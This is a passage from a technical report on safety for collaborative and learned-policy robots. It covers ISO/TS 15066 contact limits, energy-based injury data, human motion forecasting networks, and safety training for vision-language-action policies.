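### Brief blows, steady pressure and trapped hands

Those two speeds apply to quasi-static contact, in which the robot keeps pressing. Transient contact is a blow that lasts less than half a second. Tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. The standard therefore at least doubles the force limits for transient contact, except on the skull, forehead and face, and doubling the force limit doubles the allowed speed.

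Whether the body part can move away also matters. A hand in mid-air recoils when a gripper hits it, but a hand lying on the tray can be trapped. For clamped contact, the standard applies the lower, quasi-static force limits, but its formula still treats the hand as a free mass of 0.6 kilograms. Zanella and colleagues argue that a clamped hand behaves as if it had infinite mass, so the robot's whole effective mass should replace the reduced mass.

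| With a 3 kg robot | Hand | Chest | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force limit, quasi-static | 140 N | 140 N | 65 N |
| Speed limit, transient | 1.45 m/s | 1.06 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Speed limit, quasi-static | 0.72 m/s | 0.53 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Speed limit, clamped | 0.30 m/s | 0.51 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

The correction barely changes the limit for the chest, which was almost immovable anyway, but it cuts the hand's limit by more than half. In this model, an arm that hit a clamped hand at the standard's 0.72 metres per second would press on it with about 343 newtons, which is above even the transient limit of 280 newtons. Hands near a tray are what a packing robot is likely to trap.

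A controller that cannot tell which body part the robot might hit has to assume it will be the face, which has the lowest speed limit. For a Franka Panda, a light research arm, Zanella and colleagues put that limit at about 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if the robot could trap the person's head. With good tracking of the person and no risk of clamping, the robot could move more than ten times as fast near the person's torso or arms. Power and force limiting doesn't require predicting how the person will move, but the robot has to move slowly if it doesn't know where the person is.

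The v in the formula is also a relative speed, so the person's own movement counts. A hand that swings into the robot at 1.6 metres per second exceeds the 1.45 allowed for a brief blow, even if the robot is still. Thumm and colleagues assume, as most work on this mode does, that people do not actively move into a harmful contact. That is reasonable for someone who can see the arm, but weaker for a worker who reaches behind without looking.

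### Where the limits come from

Most of the force limits are based on when people feel pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Pain usually starts well before injury, so it is a cautious measure. But they tested only slow pressing, and the limits for impacts are multiples of those results. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 are preliminary because they are based on unverified data from the literature. The survey cites a study that measured pain thresholds at 28 places on 112 people.

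The force a person can safely withstand also depends on the shape of the object. In another study that the survey cites, the impact threshold at the deltoid, the muscle over the shoulder, was about 272 newtons for a cylinder and 168 for a wedge. Zanella and colleagues say that the standard's force values assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre. If the limit is really on pressure, the permitted force and speed both shrink in proportion to the area. The corner of a bracket that touches five square millimetres of skin would then be limited to a twentieth of the speed. For contact with a hand, that would reduce the limit from 0.72 metres per second to less than 4 centimetres per second.

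Volunteers can report when pressure begins to hurt, but researchers can't injure them to find out when skin breaks. A group at the Technical University of Munich therefore used the small dew claws on pigs' front feet in place of fingers, and struck them with an edge, a wedge and a metal sheet 1.6 millimetres thick. In the first study, they dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kilograms onto a fixed claw at 0.2 to 2 metres per second to imitate clamping. In the second, a pendulum struck tissue that could swing away.

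A third study, *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026), covers glancing blows. It reports 1,080 impacts at 1, 1.5 and 2 metres per second, with five robot masses and two human arm masses. There were 27 skin cuts at an impact angle of 45 degrees and 80 at 70 degrees. Glancing blows did less damage than perpendicular ones, so limits based on perpendicular blows also cover glancing ones.

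For each type of injury, Kirschner and colleagues set the limit at the fifth percentile of the energies that caused it. About one injury in twenty therefore happened below the limit. Pig skin is also an imperfect substitute for human skin, since it is between 1 and 6 millimetres thick, while the skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 millimetres thick. These are the best data available for sharp contact at low energies, but an engineer would want to add a safety margin.

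SARA shield takes its sharp-contact limits from the first two pig studies and its blunt-contact limits from the standard. Its energy limits for a hand are below, along with the speed each allows if the robot has an effective mass of 3 kilograms and all of its kinetic energy counts toward the limit.

| Shape that hits the hand | Clamped | Free to recoil |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J (0.57 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.57 m/s) |
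| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.18 m/s) | 2.0 J (1.15 m/s) |
| Edge | 0.02 J (0.12 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.50 m/s) |
| Sheet | 0.11 J (0.27 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.77 m/s) |

An edge may strike a free hand with almost 19 times as much energy as a clamped one, or at about four times the speed. Oddly, the table also allows a wedge to strike a free hand with four times as much energy as a blunt surface, because the blunt limit marks the onset of pain and the wedge limit marks damage to dead skin. A wedge moving at 1.15 metres per second might therefore cause a worker considerable pain without cutting the skin.

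### Disputes over mass, edges and the fixed speed

Under the standard, the robot's effective mass is half the total mass of its moving parts plus the payload. This formula is easy to apply, but it ignores the arm's posture. A bent arm is easy to push back in some directions, while a nearly straight one is very hard to push back along its length. Engineers can account for this by instead using the reflected mass, which they compute from the joint angles, the distribution of mass along the arm and the direction of impact.

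Zanella and colleagues compared the half-mass rule with reflected mass across the Panda's workspace. The rule gives 5.5 kilograms, which lowered the average speed limit for the chest to 57 percent of the limit based on reflected mass. For the hand the figure was 90 percent, because a light hand recoils and extra robot mass adds little to the force. The rule is therefore usually too cautious, but in some postures the reflected mass exceeds 5.5 kilograms. If it is 10 kilograms, a robot moving at the speed the rule allows would hit a chest with about 28 percent more force than the limit.

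Calculating the reflected mass requires the direction of a collision that has not happened yet. Thumm and colleagues avoid this requirement by counting the arm's kinetic energy from every joint between the base and the part that might touch the person, whatever the direction. Their method still requires an accurate model of the arm and its load.

Sharp edges are a more serious problem for the standard. Thumm and colleagues conclude from the first pig study that the standard's limits are too high to prevent skin damage when an edge hits a clamped hand. Its energy limit for a hand is about 25 times the value that SARA shield uses for an edge. The standard's figures came from blunt contact, so it is fair to criticize only those who apply them to a tool with corners.

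The standard also offers a reduced-speed mode, in which any contact counts as safe if the robot moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second. An installer sets one number and needs no sensors to track people, and Zanella and colleagues note that many small firms prefer simple, inexpensive arrangements. But a single speed cannot suit every mass and shape. At 0.25 metres per second, a 3-kilogram robot has 0.094 joules of kinetic energy, nearly five times the limit for an edge against a clamped hand. With a blunt surface, the force on a clamped hand in the spring model reaches the 280-newton transient limit at an effective mass of about 17 kilograms. Large industrial arms can exceed that mass, and so might a humanoid that leans its body into a movement.

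In November 2025, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, sued the company. The suit alleges that Figure fired the plaintiff for warning executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denies the allegations and says the dismissal was for poor performance. Published impact tests would be better evidence of how hard the robots can hit than allegations in a lawsuit. The standard's quasi-static force limit for the skull is 130 newtons, which is based on pain and is far below the force that breaks bone.

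### Combining separation and contact limits

A robot that always moves slowly enough to keep contact below injury limits wastes time when nobody is near. Several research groups therefore use separation monitoring at a distance and contact limits close up. Tonola and colleagues write both as limits on the robot's speed towards the person, which makes them easy to compare. With the values Parma and colleagues used for the standard monitor, the permitted speed falls to 0.30 metres per second at a gap of about 0.74 metres. The contact limit for a blunt 3-kilogram robot and a clamped hand is also 0.30 metres per second. A combined controller could hold that speed at smaller gaps, whereas the monitor alone would stop the arm at 0.49 metres.

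In a simpler version, the robot runs at full speed while everyone is more than a fixed distance from its base and slows to 0.25 metres per second when someone comes closer. However, distance is a crude guide to harm. A gripper rising from the tray and one descending towards it may be equally far from the worker's hand, but only the descending one can trap the hand.

SARA shield separates these cases. It uses the reachable sets from its basic checking loop to find every contact that could happen before the robot stops, and treats each one as clamped unless it can rule clamping out. It looks for two ways of trapping a person, either between the robot and a fixed object such as the bench, or between two parts of the robot. Any of the following is enough to rule one out:

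- The body part cannot reach the fixed object, or cannot reach both parts of the robot, in the time available.
- The gap is wider than the body part. For this test, the filter uses the 95th percentile of German body measurements.
- The robot is moving away from the surface. The filter checks every point on the moving part, because an arm can swing its nearest point away from a wall while another point closes in.
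- For two parts of the robot, the arm's design prevents them from pinching anything.

Two hands can also be stacked under the gripper, and each might pass the width test alone. The filter therefore treats body parts that could touch as one larger part, adds their widths, and applies the lowest of their energy limits. After classifying a contact as clamped or free, it compares the robot's energy with the limit for that type. It rejects the planned movement if the energy would exceed the limit at any moment when contact is possible.

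Thumm and colleagues tested the effect on productivity with recordings of six people, who each spent three minutes on five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They replayed the 30 recordings beside a simulated arm and measured how much of its planned motion the arm completed.

| Method, with a blunt tool | Motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
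| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment, no contact allowed | 59.2% |
| Full speed beyond 0.73 m, 0.25 m/s inside it | 64.5% |
| Energy limits, every contact treated as clamped | 82.3% |
| SARA shield with contact classification | 92.6% |

Most of the gain over the method that forbids contact comes from the energy limits, and classification adds another ten percentage points. The participants had worked beside a stationary robot, so the recordings don't capture how people behave when an arm moves quickly and close to them. In a smaller test with a real arm and an edged tool, SARA shield completed 93.7 percent of the motion, against 55.9 percent for the method that forbids contact. This suggests the simulated result was not just a product of the recordings.

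The group also checked that the arm stayed within its limits. They drove it into a certified force gauge, with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, and no reading exceeded the limit. In another test, a pendulum stood in for a body part that can recoil, and it never received more energy than the filter allowed. These tests confirm that the software enforces its limits, but they do not test the limits themselves, which still depend on volunteers' reports of pain and on data from pigs' feet.

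### When the policy can pick up anything

An engineer can measure the corners of a programmed arm's tool once because the tool stays the same, but a robot running a general-purpose policy may pick up a sponge and then a knife. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) applies energy limits to learned policies that output action chunks, including in trials where a robot takes blocks from a person's hand or feeds someone with a fork. The limit can vary with the type of contact, the shape of the part that touches the person and the body part at risk. A limit of zero is equivalent to separation monitoring. A filter could use the blunt limit for a sponge, the edge limit for a bracket and zero for a knife.

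That requires something to identify the object. If a vision model does it, the proof that contact cannot injure depends on a learned model again, and that model may misclassify a craft knife as a marker pen. The engineer could instead always assume the object has an edge. In the simulation, this had almost no effect on how much of the motion SARA shield completed. It completed 92.5 percent with sharp tools, because most possible contacts left the person free to recoil. But the edges in the pig studies were right-angled pieces of aluminium. A kitchen knife cuts at much lower energy, and no limit in either table covers it.

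The weight of a held object causes a similar problem. If the 3-kilogram robot lifts a 5-kilogram pan of water, its speed limit for contact with a chest falls from 0.53 to about 0.34 metres per second. Once the robot has lifted the pan, it can estimate the load from the torque in its joints, and the filter can then lower the limit.

Limiting a robot's kinetic energy does not prevent burns. A hot pan can burn someone at any speed, even when it is stationary, because the burn depends on the pan's temperature and the length of contact. A kinetic energy limit also does not protect against a leaking bottle of solvent or a live wire.

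The robot's fingers can also crush a worker's thumb while the arm stands still and the filter measures almost no kinetic energy. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* found no standard for pinching and crushing by multi-fingered hands. A separate limit on grip force would help, but a grip firm enough to hold a heavy bracket may be too strong for a thumb.

Developers can also restrict what the robot may pick up, which is practical in a packing cell but much less so in a kitchen. According to the survey, practical deployments pair learned policies with fixed limits on speed and force and with zones that the robot may not enter. When the robot is holding a knife or a hot pan, only the zones protect people, and the robot again needs the long stopping distances of separation monitoring.

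## Forecast where the person will move

Separation monitoring requires long stopping distances mostly because it assumes that the worker may rush at the robot at any moment, which people almost never do. Someone at a packing bench spends the shift reaching for the same few places and standing still to read labels. In the two factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues filmed, people kept mostly to a compact area in front of the fixture and rarely entered large parts of the protective zone. Supporters of forecasting still want the robot to stop before contact, but they would plan for the worker's likely movement instead of the fastest one possible.

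Forecasting could let a robot move much faster near people. With the values that Parma and colleagues used for the standard monitor, an arm 1 metre from a worker may approach at 0.56 metres per second, because it has to allow for the worker covering 60 centimetres before it stops. If a forecast showed the worker staying put, and engineers allowed 20 centimetres for error, the arm could approach at about 1.33 metres per second. But it would then need 0.68 seconds to react and stop instead of 0.38, so the forecast would have to hold for nearly twice as long, and errors grow the further ahead a forecast goes.

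### From camera images to future positions

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes each step from filming a worker to forecasting their movement. Two cameras film the worker from different positions. A detection network marks 13 joints in each image and estimates how far off each mark may be, and software combines the two views into 3D joint positions. The system bases its forecast on the last two seconds of movement, stored as 50 poses at 25 per second.

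The forecasting network then extends the movement by ten poses, or 0.4 seconds. For each future joint it outputs a position and a covariance matrix, which describes how widely the true position may scatter around the forecast in each direction. During training, the network learns this spread by keeping the following quantity small for every joint:

½ log|Q| + ½ dᵀQ⁻¹d

Here d is the difference between the forecast and the true position, and Q is the covariance matrix. A narrow spread makes the first term small but magnifies any error in the second, and a wide spread does the opposite, so the network scores best when the spread matches its typical errors.

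On a fast desktop computer, a forecast took a median of 66 milliseconds. The forecasting network needed less than 5 milliseconds, while checking whether the images and movements resembled the training data took about 45. This computing time uses up part of the 0.4 seconds that the forecast covers, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 centimetres in that time. Beyond the last forecast pose, the system reverts to assuming that the body may move at 2 metres per second. An arm that needs 0.68 seconds to stop would therefore need another 56 centimetres of separation for the 0.28 seconds that the forecast doesn't cover.

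Some systems forecast much less of the body. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) track one hand with a single depth camera and forecast only its path. This needs less equipment and computing, but gives the planner no forecast for the worker's elbow or head.

### What the main designs add

Every forecaster has to outperform a simple baseline that repeats the last observed pose. This baseline is often nearly right because most of the body hardly moves in a tenth of a second. In *Back to MLP*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2022) trace how successive designs have tried to improve on it.

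The first deep-learning forecasters were recurrent networks, which read poses one at a time and keep a running summary of them. They have trouble using movements from much earlier in the sequence, and some early versions produced a visible jump between the last real pose and the first forecast pose.

Many later designs begin with a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each joint's path as a sum of slow and fast waves. If x₀ to x_{T−1} are the past values of one coordinate, the strength of wave i is, up to a constant, Σⱼ xⱼ cos(π(2j + 1)i/2T). A smooth reach consists mostly of slow waves, so the network can give more weight to the overall movement and little to camera jitter. Transformers add attention, which compares the latest movement with earlier stretches of the recording and builds the forecast mainly from those that resemble it. This should suit packing, where a worker repeats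 the same reach hundreds of times. The camera system of Thumm and colleagues adapts a design of this type.

Graph networks treat the joints as connected points and learn how the movement of one relates to the movement of another. For example, a shoulder starting to turn helps predict where the wrist will go. Each layer computes σ(AXW), where X holds the data for every joint at every moment, A mixes information across joints and moments, W mixes the features of each joint, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. *Pose Forecasting in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sampieri, D'Amely di Melendugno and colleagues, 2022) splits A into one part for joints and one for time and removes many of the connections. The resulting network, SeS-GCN, has only about 59,000 weights and produces a forecast in 2.3 milliseconds.

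Guo and colleagues left out both the graph and the attention. Their network, siMLPe, applies the cosine transform and then a stack of plain layers, most of which combine information across time. It predicts how far each joint will move from its last position. It has 140,000 weights, compared with millions in rival designs, yet it was at least as accurate on average as the more elaborate networks they compared it with.

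These networks usually predict a single future, which is a problem when a worker might do either of two things. If half the reaches from a pose go left to the tape and half go right to the labels, the forecast with the smallest average error lies in the middle, where the hand never goes. Generative models avoid this by producing several complete futures, for example by starting from random noise and refining it into a movement. A planner can then keep the robot arm away from both the tape and the labels. This takes more computing, since each future needs its own run or output.

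In *SPARC*, Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026) compared 18 forecasters on nine combinations of dataset and test procedure. A fine-tuned version of siMLPe had the best average rank for accuracy, at 2.2. The best generative model averaged 6.1, although generative models are not designed to minimize average error. SeS-GCN, which is only four years old, averaged 13.4.

Their own method, SPARC, adds a spread to a simple network without repeated runs. It multiplies the network's basic covariance matrix by

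κ = 1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ

where φ is the network's internal description of the current movement and Λ summarizes those descriptions over the training data. For a familiar movement κ stays close to 1, and it grows for an unfamiliar one. On the benchmark Human3.6M, the tenth of cases with the highest κ had 1.79 times the average error. That makes κ a useful warning but a weak one, because the other nine tenths of the cases still accounted for about 82 percent of the total error.

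### Average errors and what they hide

Researchers usually report the mean per-joint position error. For a given moment in the future, it is the average distance between the forecast and true positions of the V joints:

E = (1/V) Σᵥ ‖x̂ᵥ − xᵥ‖

They then average this over all test cases. Most of them use Human3.6M, a collection of 3.6 million poses recorded in a motion-capture studio as actors walked, ate, phoned or sat down. The table gives errors in millimetres. The last row comes from Thumm and colleagues and the others from Guo and colleagues.

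| Forecaster | 80 ms | 160 ms | 320 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last pose | 23.8 | 44.4 | 76.1 | 88.2 |
| Recurrent network | 25.0 | 46.2 | 77.0 | 88.3 |
| A single plain layer | 14.0 | 33.2 | 68.0 | 81.5 |
| Attention with cosine transform | 10.4 | 22.6 | 47.1 | 58.3 |
| Graph network | 10.6 | 23.1 | 47.1 | 57.9 |
| siMLPe | 9.6 | 21.7 | 46.3 | 57.3 |
| Forecaster in the camera system | 22.0 | 30.7 | 56.1 | 69.4 |

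The recurrent network was no more accurate than a baseline that repeats the person's last pose. siMLPe's error was 60 percent lower than the baseline's when forecasting 80 milliseconds ahead, but only 35 percent lower at 400 milliseconds, which is roughly the time a robot needs to stop. At one second, it was 20 percent lower.

The forecaster built for safety is less accurate than the best of the other forecasters. Thumm and colleagues think this is because it covers 13 joints instead of the usual 22. Its error at 80 milliseconds also rose from 16.5 to 22.0 during the later stages of training, when the network learned to estimate the spread of its errors. That can be a sensible trade for a safety system, since a controller can allow for an error if it has an estimate of how large the error may be.

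An average forecast error of 57 millimetres is not directly comparable to the 64 centimetres that a person could cover in 0.4 seconds under the worst-case rule, because an average can hide rare large errors. If 99 forecasts are off by 5 centimetres and the hundredth by 75, the average is still 57 millimetres, but the hundredth error is large enough that the robot could bring its gripper down on a person's hand. Averaging over the body hides errors in the same way. When 21 joints are off by 4 centimetres and one hand by 40, the mean error is 56 millimetres. Hands move the most and work closest to the robot, so they tend to have the largest errors and the greatest exposure.

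The test data are also narrow, since all the test recordings in the standard split come from a single person. Errors vary widely with the activity. One second ahead, siMLPe was off by 56 millimetres for walking, which is repetitive, and by 169 for posing. Nobody in the studio was working beside a robot. Laplaza, Moreno and Sanfeliu (2024), in *Enhancing Robotic Collaborative Tasks Through Contextual Human Motion Prediction and Intention Inference*, argue that people move differently near a robot, so a network trained on the usual datasets learns the wrong distribution of movements. They recorded new data of people exchanging objects with a robot and harvesting grapes beside one.

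### What robots gained from forecasts

Imperfect forecasts can still help. In an early study, *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah had people work beside a robot that adapted its motion to them and beside one that did not. People finished 5.6 percent sooner with the adaptive robot, although their average distance from it was 15 percent greater. They also reported feeling safer and more comfortable.

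*Proactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Cooperation* (Basei, Lamon and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting more directly. Ten people aged 23 to 31 assembled blocks for five minutes while a UR5e arm moved objects through the same area. A camera tracked their joints 30 times a second, and a network forecast their next second of movement. The planner searched a grid of possible gripper positions for the quickest route, calculated when the arm would reach each one, and discarded any that would be too close to the person's predicted body position at that time. The team compared this planner with one that used only the person's current position.

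| Average result | Current position only | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.7 | 15.5 |
| Stops followed by a new plan, per task | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Changes of plan while moving, per task | 0.49 | 2.66 |
| Planning time | 0.18 s | 0.21 s |

With forecasts, the robot completed 22 percent more tasks and made about half as many stops. It changed its plan more often, but mostly without stopping. Basei and colleagues had not retrained the network on their own participants, so the gain did not depend on data from that bench. They call the results preliminary. They had advised participants to move as little as possible in front of the robot, which probably made their motion easier to forecast than it would be on an ordinary shift.

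In this experiment the robot used the forecasts to choose its path, while the measured distance to the person still limited its speed. If the person moved unexpectedly, the robot stopped and switched to an emergency plan, which the software could compute in a hundredth of a second, so a wrong forecast delayed the robot. Lopez and colleagues give forecasts a larger role. For each step of the planned motion, their controller looks for a flat plane with the forecast hand on one side and the whole arm on the other, and it requires the plan to end with the arm at rest. This keeps the moving arm from hitting the hand, as long as the hand moves as forecast. If it doesn't, they rely on the robot's design to keep the contact mild.

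Forecasts can also change what the robot tries to do. In *Human intention recognition by deep LSTM and transformer networks*, a person and a robot arm put copper rings into slots at the same time. A network uses the path of the person's hand to estimate which slot the hand is heading for, and the robot picks a different target if its own is the same slot or the one beside it. A person and a robot cannot stay apart when they carry an object together. In a pilot study in *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2026), learned predictions of the shared movement led to lower forces between person and robot than a conventional planner did.

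People may value anticipation even when it saves no time. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) asked 18 participants to build a coloured tower from memory alone, with a robot that helped on request, or with one that offered bricks and pointed out mistakes unasked. The robot's help made the work slower, yet 67 percent of participants preferred the robot that helped unasked. That robot anticipated what people needed, which is different from predicting where their arms will be.

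It is less clear how much of the productivity gain requires forecasting. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* reports that better detection of body parts, with no forecast, shortened a screwdriving cycle by more than 15 percent compared with laser scanners. Scanners require a large allowance for undetected limbs, which cameras can reduce. Tonola and colleagues' fast replanning also raised efficiency without predicting movement. These experiments used different tasks and baselines, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods. But a factory that still relies on scanners could try better sensing first, because it carries less risk than trusting a forecast.

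### Collision warnings at an industrial bench

Sampieri and colleagues tested whether forecasts can warn of collisions, using CHICO, a dataset they recorded for the purpose. It shows 20 operators working with a KUKA arm at a bench 90 centimetres wide, on seven tasks that include moving tiles, polishing and hammering. The team limited the arm to 0.2 metres per second because it expected operators to run into it, and operators ran into it 226 times.

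On movements without collisions, SeS-GCN had an average error of 49 millimetres at 0.4 seconds and 85 at one second. Repeating the last pose gave an error of 111 millimetres at one second. The error for the right hand was 126 millimetres.

For the collision test, each network received 0.4 seconds of movement as input and forecast the next second. A program compared the forecast with the arm's known path and gave a warning if any part of the body would come within 13 centimetres of it. The test recordings showed two operators and contained 21 collisions. In the table, precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of collisions that the program warned about.

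| Forecaster | Average error at 1 s | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT-RNN-GCN | 91.6 mm | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| MSR-GCN | 90.7 mm | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| STS-GCN | 87.4 mm | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| SeS-GCN | 85.3 mm | 0.84 | 0.54 |

SeS-GCN missed 46 percent of the collisions, and 16 percent of its warnings were false. Every network missed more than a third of the collisions. Average error was a poor guide to these results. MSR-GCN and DCT-RNN-GCN differ by less than a millimetre in average error, but MSR-GCN missed 70 percent of the collisions and DCT-RNN-GCN missed 42 percent. There were only 21 collisions, so small differences mean little, and the gap between SeS-GCN and STS-GCN may be only one or two cases.

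One reason is that the typical error in forecasting a hand's position one second ahead was almost as large as the 13-centimetre threshold. Engineers could raise the threshold to catch more collisions, but this would also produce more false warnings. Another reason is that the team had left all collisions out of the training data so that the networks would learn normal collaboration. A network trained only on workers avoiding the arm is likely to forecast that they will avoid it again. Many of the real collisions happened because the operator could not see the arm, for example while leaning over a tile to polish it or turning away with a heavy one.

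A robot this slow can stop in much less than a second, so it could use shorter forecasts, which are more accurate. Newer networks are also more accurate than SeS-GCN, but the table gives little reason to expect missed collisions to fall as much as average error.

### When people change their minds

The main objection to forecasting is that past movement does not contain the information that matters most. A worker's last two seconds of steady reaching for a tray look the same whether or not a bracket is about to slip off the bench. *Real-Time Safety Evaluation of Human Arm Operations Using a Wrist-Mounted IMU* (Inamdar, Al Hadrami and Tafrishi, 2025) notes that fatigue, distraction or haste can quickly change behaviour at work. Better networks cannot predict such a change if its cause has not yet affected the body.

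*Enhancing Context-Aware Human Motion Prediction for Efficient Robot Handovers* (2025) shows how a forecast can depend on the person's intention, which its network takes as an extra input. For the same recording, the network predicted either that the person would walk up to the robot and raise the right hand to pass an object, or that the person would stop earlier with the hand low, depending on which intention the researchers had set.

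Forecasters reply that a body cannot change course instantly. Suppose a resting hand can accelerate at 20 metres per second squared, up to a top speed of 2 metres per second. If the person makes an unexpected grab, the hand moves at most about 6 centimetres in 80 milliseconds, and a new camera image soon corrects the forecast. But in 400 milliseconds the hand can travel 70 centimetres. The reply is convincing for a robot that can stop within 100 milliseconds, but much less so for one that needs 400.

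Some forecasting methods also try to detect a change of plan early. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, found that earlier methods often infer a person's goal once and then treat it as fixed. Their robot keeps several possible explanations of what the person is doing. When the person's recent actions no longer fit, the robot gives less weight to older actions and chooses helpful actions that will also reveal the new goal. In a shared cooking task with up to 30 recipes, it settled on the right goal faster than three other methods after the person switched. This works for recipe choices, which unfold over several actions, but a sudden movement, such as grabbing a falling bracket, is over before a robot could test any explanation.

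The forecast error can itself serve as an alarm for sudden movements. Inamdar and colleagues put a motion sensor on the wrists of five people and compared the measured movement with a model's prediction 20 times a second. The gap was consistently larger when participants deliberately moved jerkily. However, the alarm can be triggered only after the movement has begun, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 10 centimetres between comparisons.

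Robots cause some sudden movements by startling people, and the speed limit from *Expectable Motion Unit* can make those movements less likely. The simulations in *PRO-MIND* (2024) used that limit to hold the probability of such movements to 15 percent. The limit can't prevent sudden movements with other causes, such as a slipping bracket. If a bracket slipped in Basei and colleagues' set-up, the distance rule would still slow or stop the arm, whatever the forecast. A controller that uses forecasts to raise the distance rule's speed limit gives up part of that protection, and its safety then depends on how often a person moves further than the forecast allows.

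## Train the policy to avoid people

Separation monitors, contact limits and motion forecasts treat a person as a moving shape. They can't distinguish a cup of cold water from a cup of hot tea. A kitchen robot may always keep the right distance from a child and still leave a pan with its handle over the edge of the stove, where the child can grab it. No stopping distance prevents that accident, because the robot may be across the room when it happens.

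Supporters of safety training argue that only the policy has the information to avoid such a mistake. It receives the camera images and the instruction, and its language model has learned from text and pictures that pans get hot and children grab things. In an example from Google DeepMind, one of its robotics models was given a video of a child near an electrical outlet and identified electric shock as the risk and 3.5 seconds as the last possible time to intervene.

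A policy can recognize a danger and still move unsafely. Plain imitation rewards it for copying recorded movements, so its ability to recognize a hot pan may not affect how it moves its arm. Safety training is meant to make the policy's movements reflect the dangers it recognizes.

### Learning from safe and unsafe examples

The simplest method still trains the policy by imitation but changes the demonstrations it learns from. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations for *LIBERO-Safety*. For each task, a person marks a few key positions for the gripper, relative to the object it should handle. A planner that knows where every obstacle is then computes a path that keeps the arm and its load from touching any of them. The key positions move with the object, so the planner can reuse them when the scene changes. This took 1.8 minutes of human work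 per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the robot by remote control.

Training on these recordings rewards the policy for imitating safe movements but still does not penalize collisions. The policy also never sees how a collision begins or how to back out of one, and Cui and colleagues list the lack of unsafe examples as a limitation. The policy does seem to learn more than a fixed detour, because it went straight to its target when they removed the obstacles from a scene, even though its demonstrations had curved around them.

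Preference training adds the unsafe examples. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, ran π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, 1,600 times in simulation and labelled each run with automatic safety rules. They then built 607 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair started from the same state and completed the task, but only one was safe. If a⁺ stands for the movements in the safe run and a⁻ for those in the unsafe one, the standard form of this training minimizes

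−log σ( β [ log π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺) − log π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻) ] )

Here π₀ is the policy before training, π is the policy during training, β sets how strongly the pairs count, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as safe movements become more likely, and unsafe ones less likely, relative to π₀. The model π0.5 builds movements by refining noise, so Fan and colleagues used a variant suited to that process.

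They repeated the training three times and tested each resulting policy on 200 new starting positions. On average, the share of runs that broke a rule fell from 15.0 to 9.2 percent, and the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. The best of the three policies still broke a rule in 5.5 percent of runs. The training makes unsafe movements less likely but doesn't rule any of them out.

### Putting a cap on average harm

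Constrained reinforcement learning lets the policy practise, usually in simulation, and scores every step twice. The reward r measures progress on the task, and the cost c measures harm. Training looks for the policy that solves

maximize E[Σₜ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over many runs and d is the highest average cost that the developers accept. A common way to do this is to maximize E[Σₜ rₜ] − λ(E[Σₜ cₜ] − d). The number λ acts as a price on harm. The training program raises it while the average cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below. Fan and colleagues describe SafeVLA, a 2025 method that trains policies this way in a purpose-built simulator, as one of the first safety-training methods for VLA policies.

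Unlike a fixed penalty, the cap lets developers state how much harm they accept without guessing how many dropped brackets are worth one bruise. But it limits only the average cost per run. Suppose the cost is 1 for every control step in which the robot presses on someone too hard, there are 50 steps a second, and the cap d is 0.5. A policy that presses too hard for one step in every other run meets the cap, but so does one that is harmless in 99 runs and crushes a hand against the bench for a full second in the hundredth.

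An average cap does imply a weak limit on rare events. If costs are never negative, the share of runs with a cost of k or more can't exceed d/k. In the example, at most one run in a hundred can include 50 or more harmful steps. To lower that to one in a million, developers would have to set d at 0.00005. Confirming that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about three million test runs without such an event. Developers could instead cap the average cost of the worst one percent of runs, which would penalize the crushed hand more heavily but still wouldn't limit the single worst run. Both caps also apply only to runs in the simulator, and a factory may contain situations that the simulator doesn't.

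### Teaching a policy to refuse

Some instructions are dangerous however carefully the robot carries them out. To train a policy to refuse them, developers need examples of robots hurting people, which they can't ethically film. *RoboShackles* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead generates these examples from real images of robot arms at work. An image-editing model alters the scene, for example by replacing the mug in a gripper with a knife and putting a human hand where the mug was going, and a video model then continues it. Other examples show less direct dangers, such as a robot turning on a tap above a full sink or pushing an object towards the edge of a shelf.

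The team trained a policy called WoG on 6,000 of these clips and 6,000 ordinary recordings. It had to reproduce the movement in the ordinary recordings and respond to the dangerous clips with a "no-op", an action so small that the robot stays still. Training also pushed the network's internal description of a dangerous scene away from its description of the harmful outcome.

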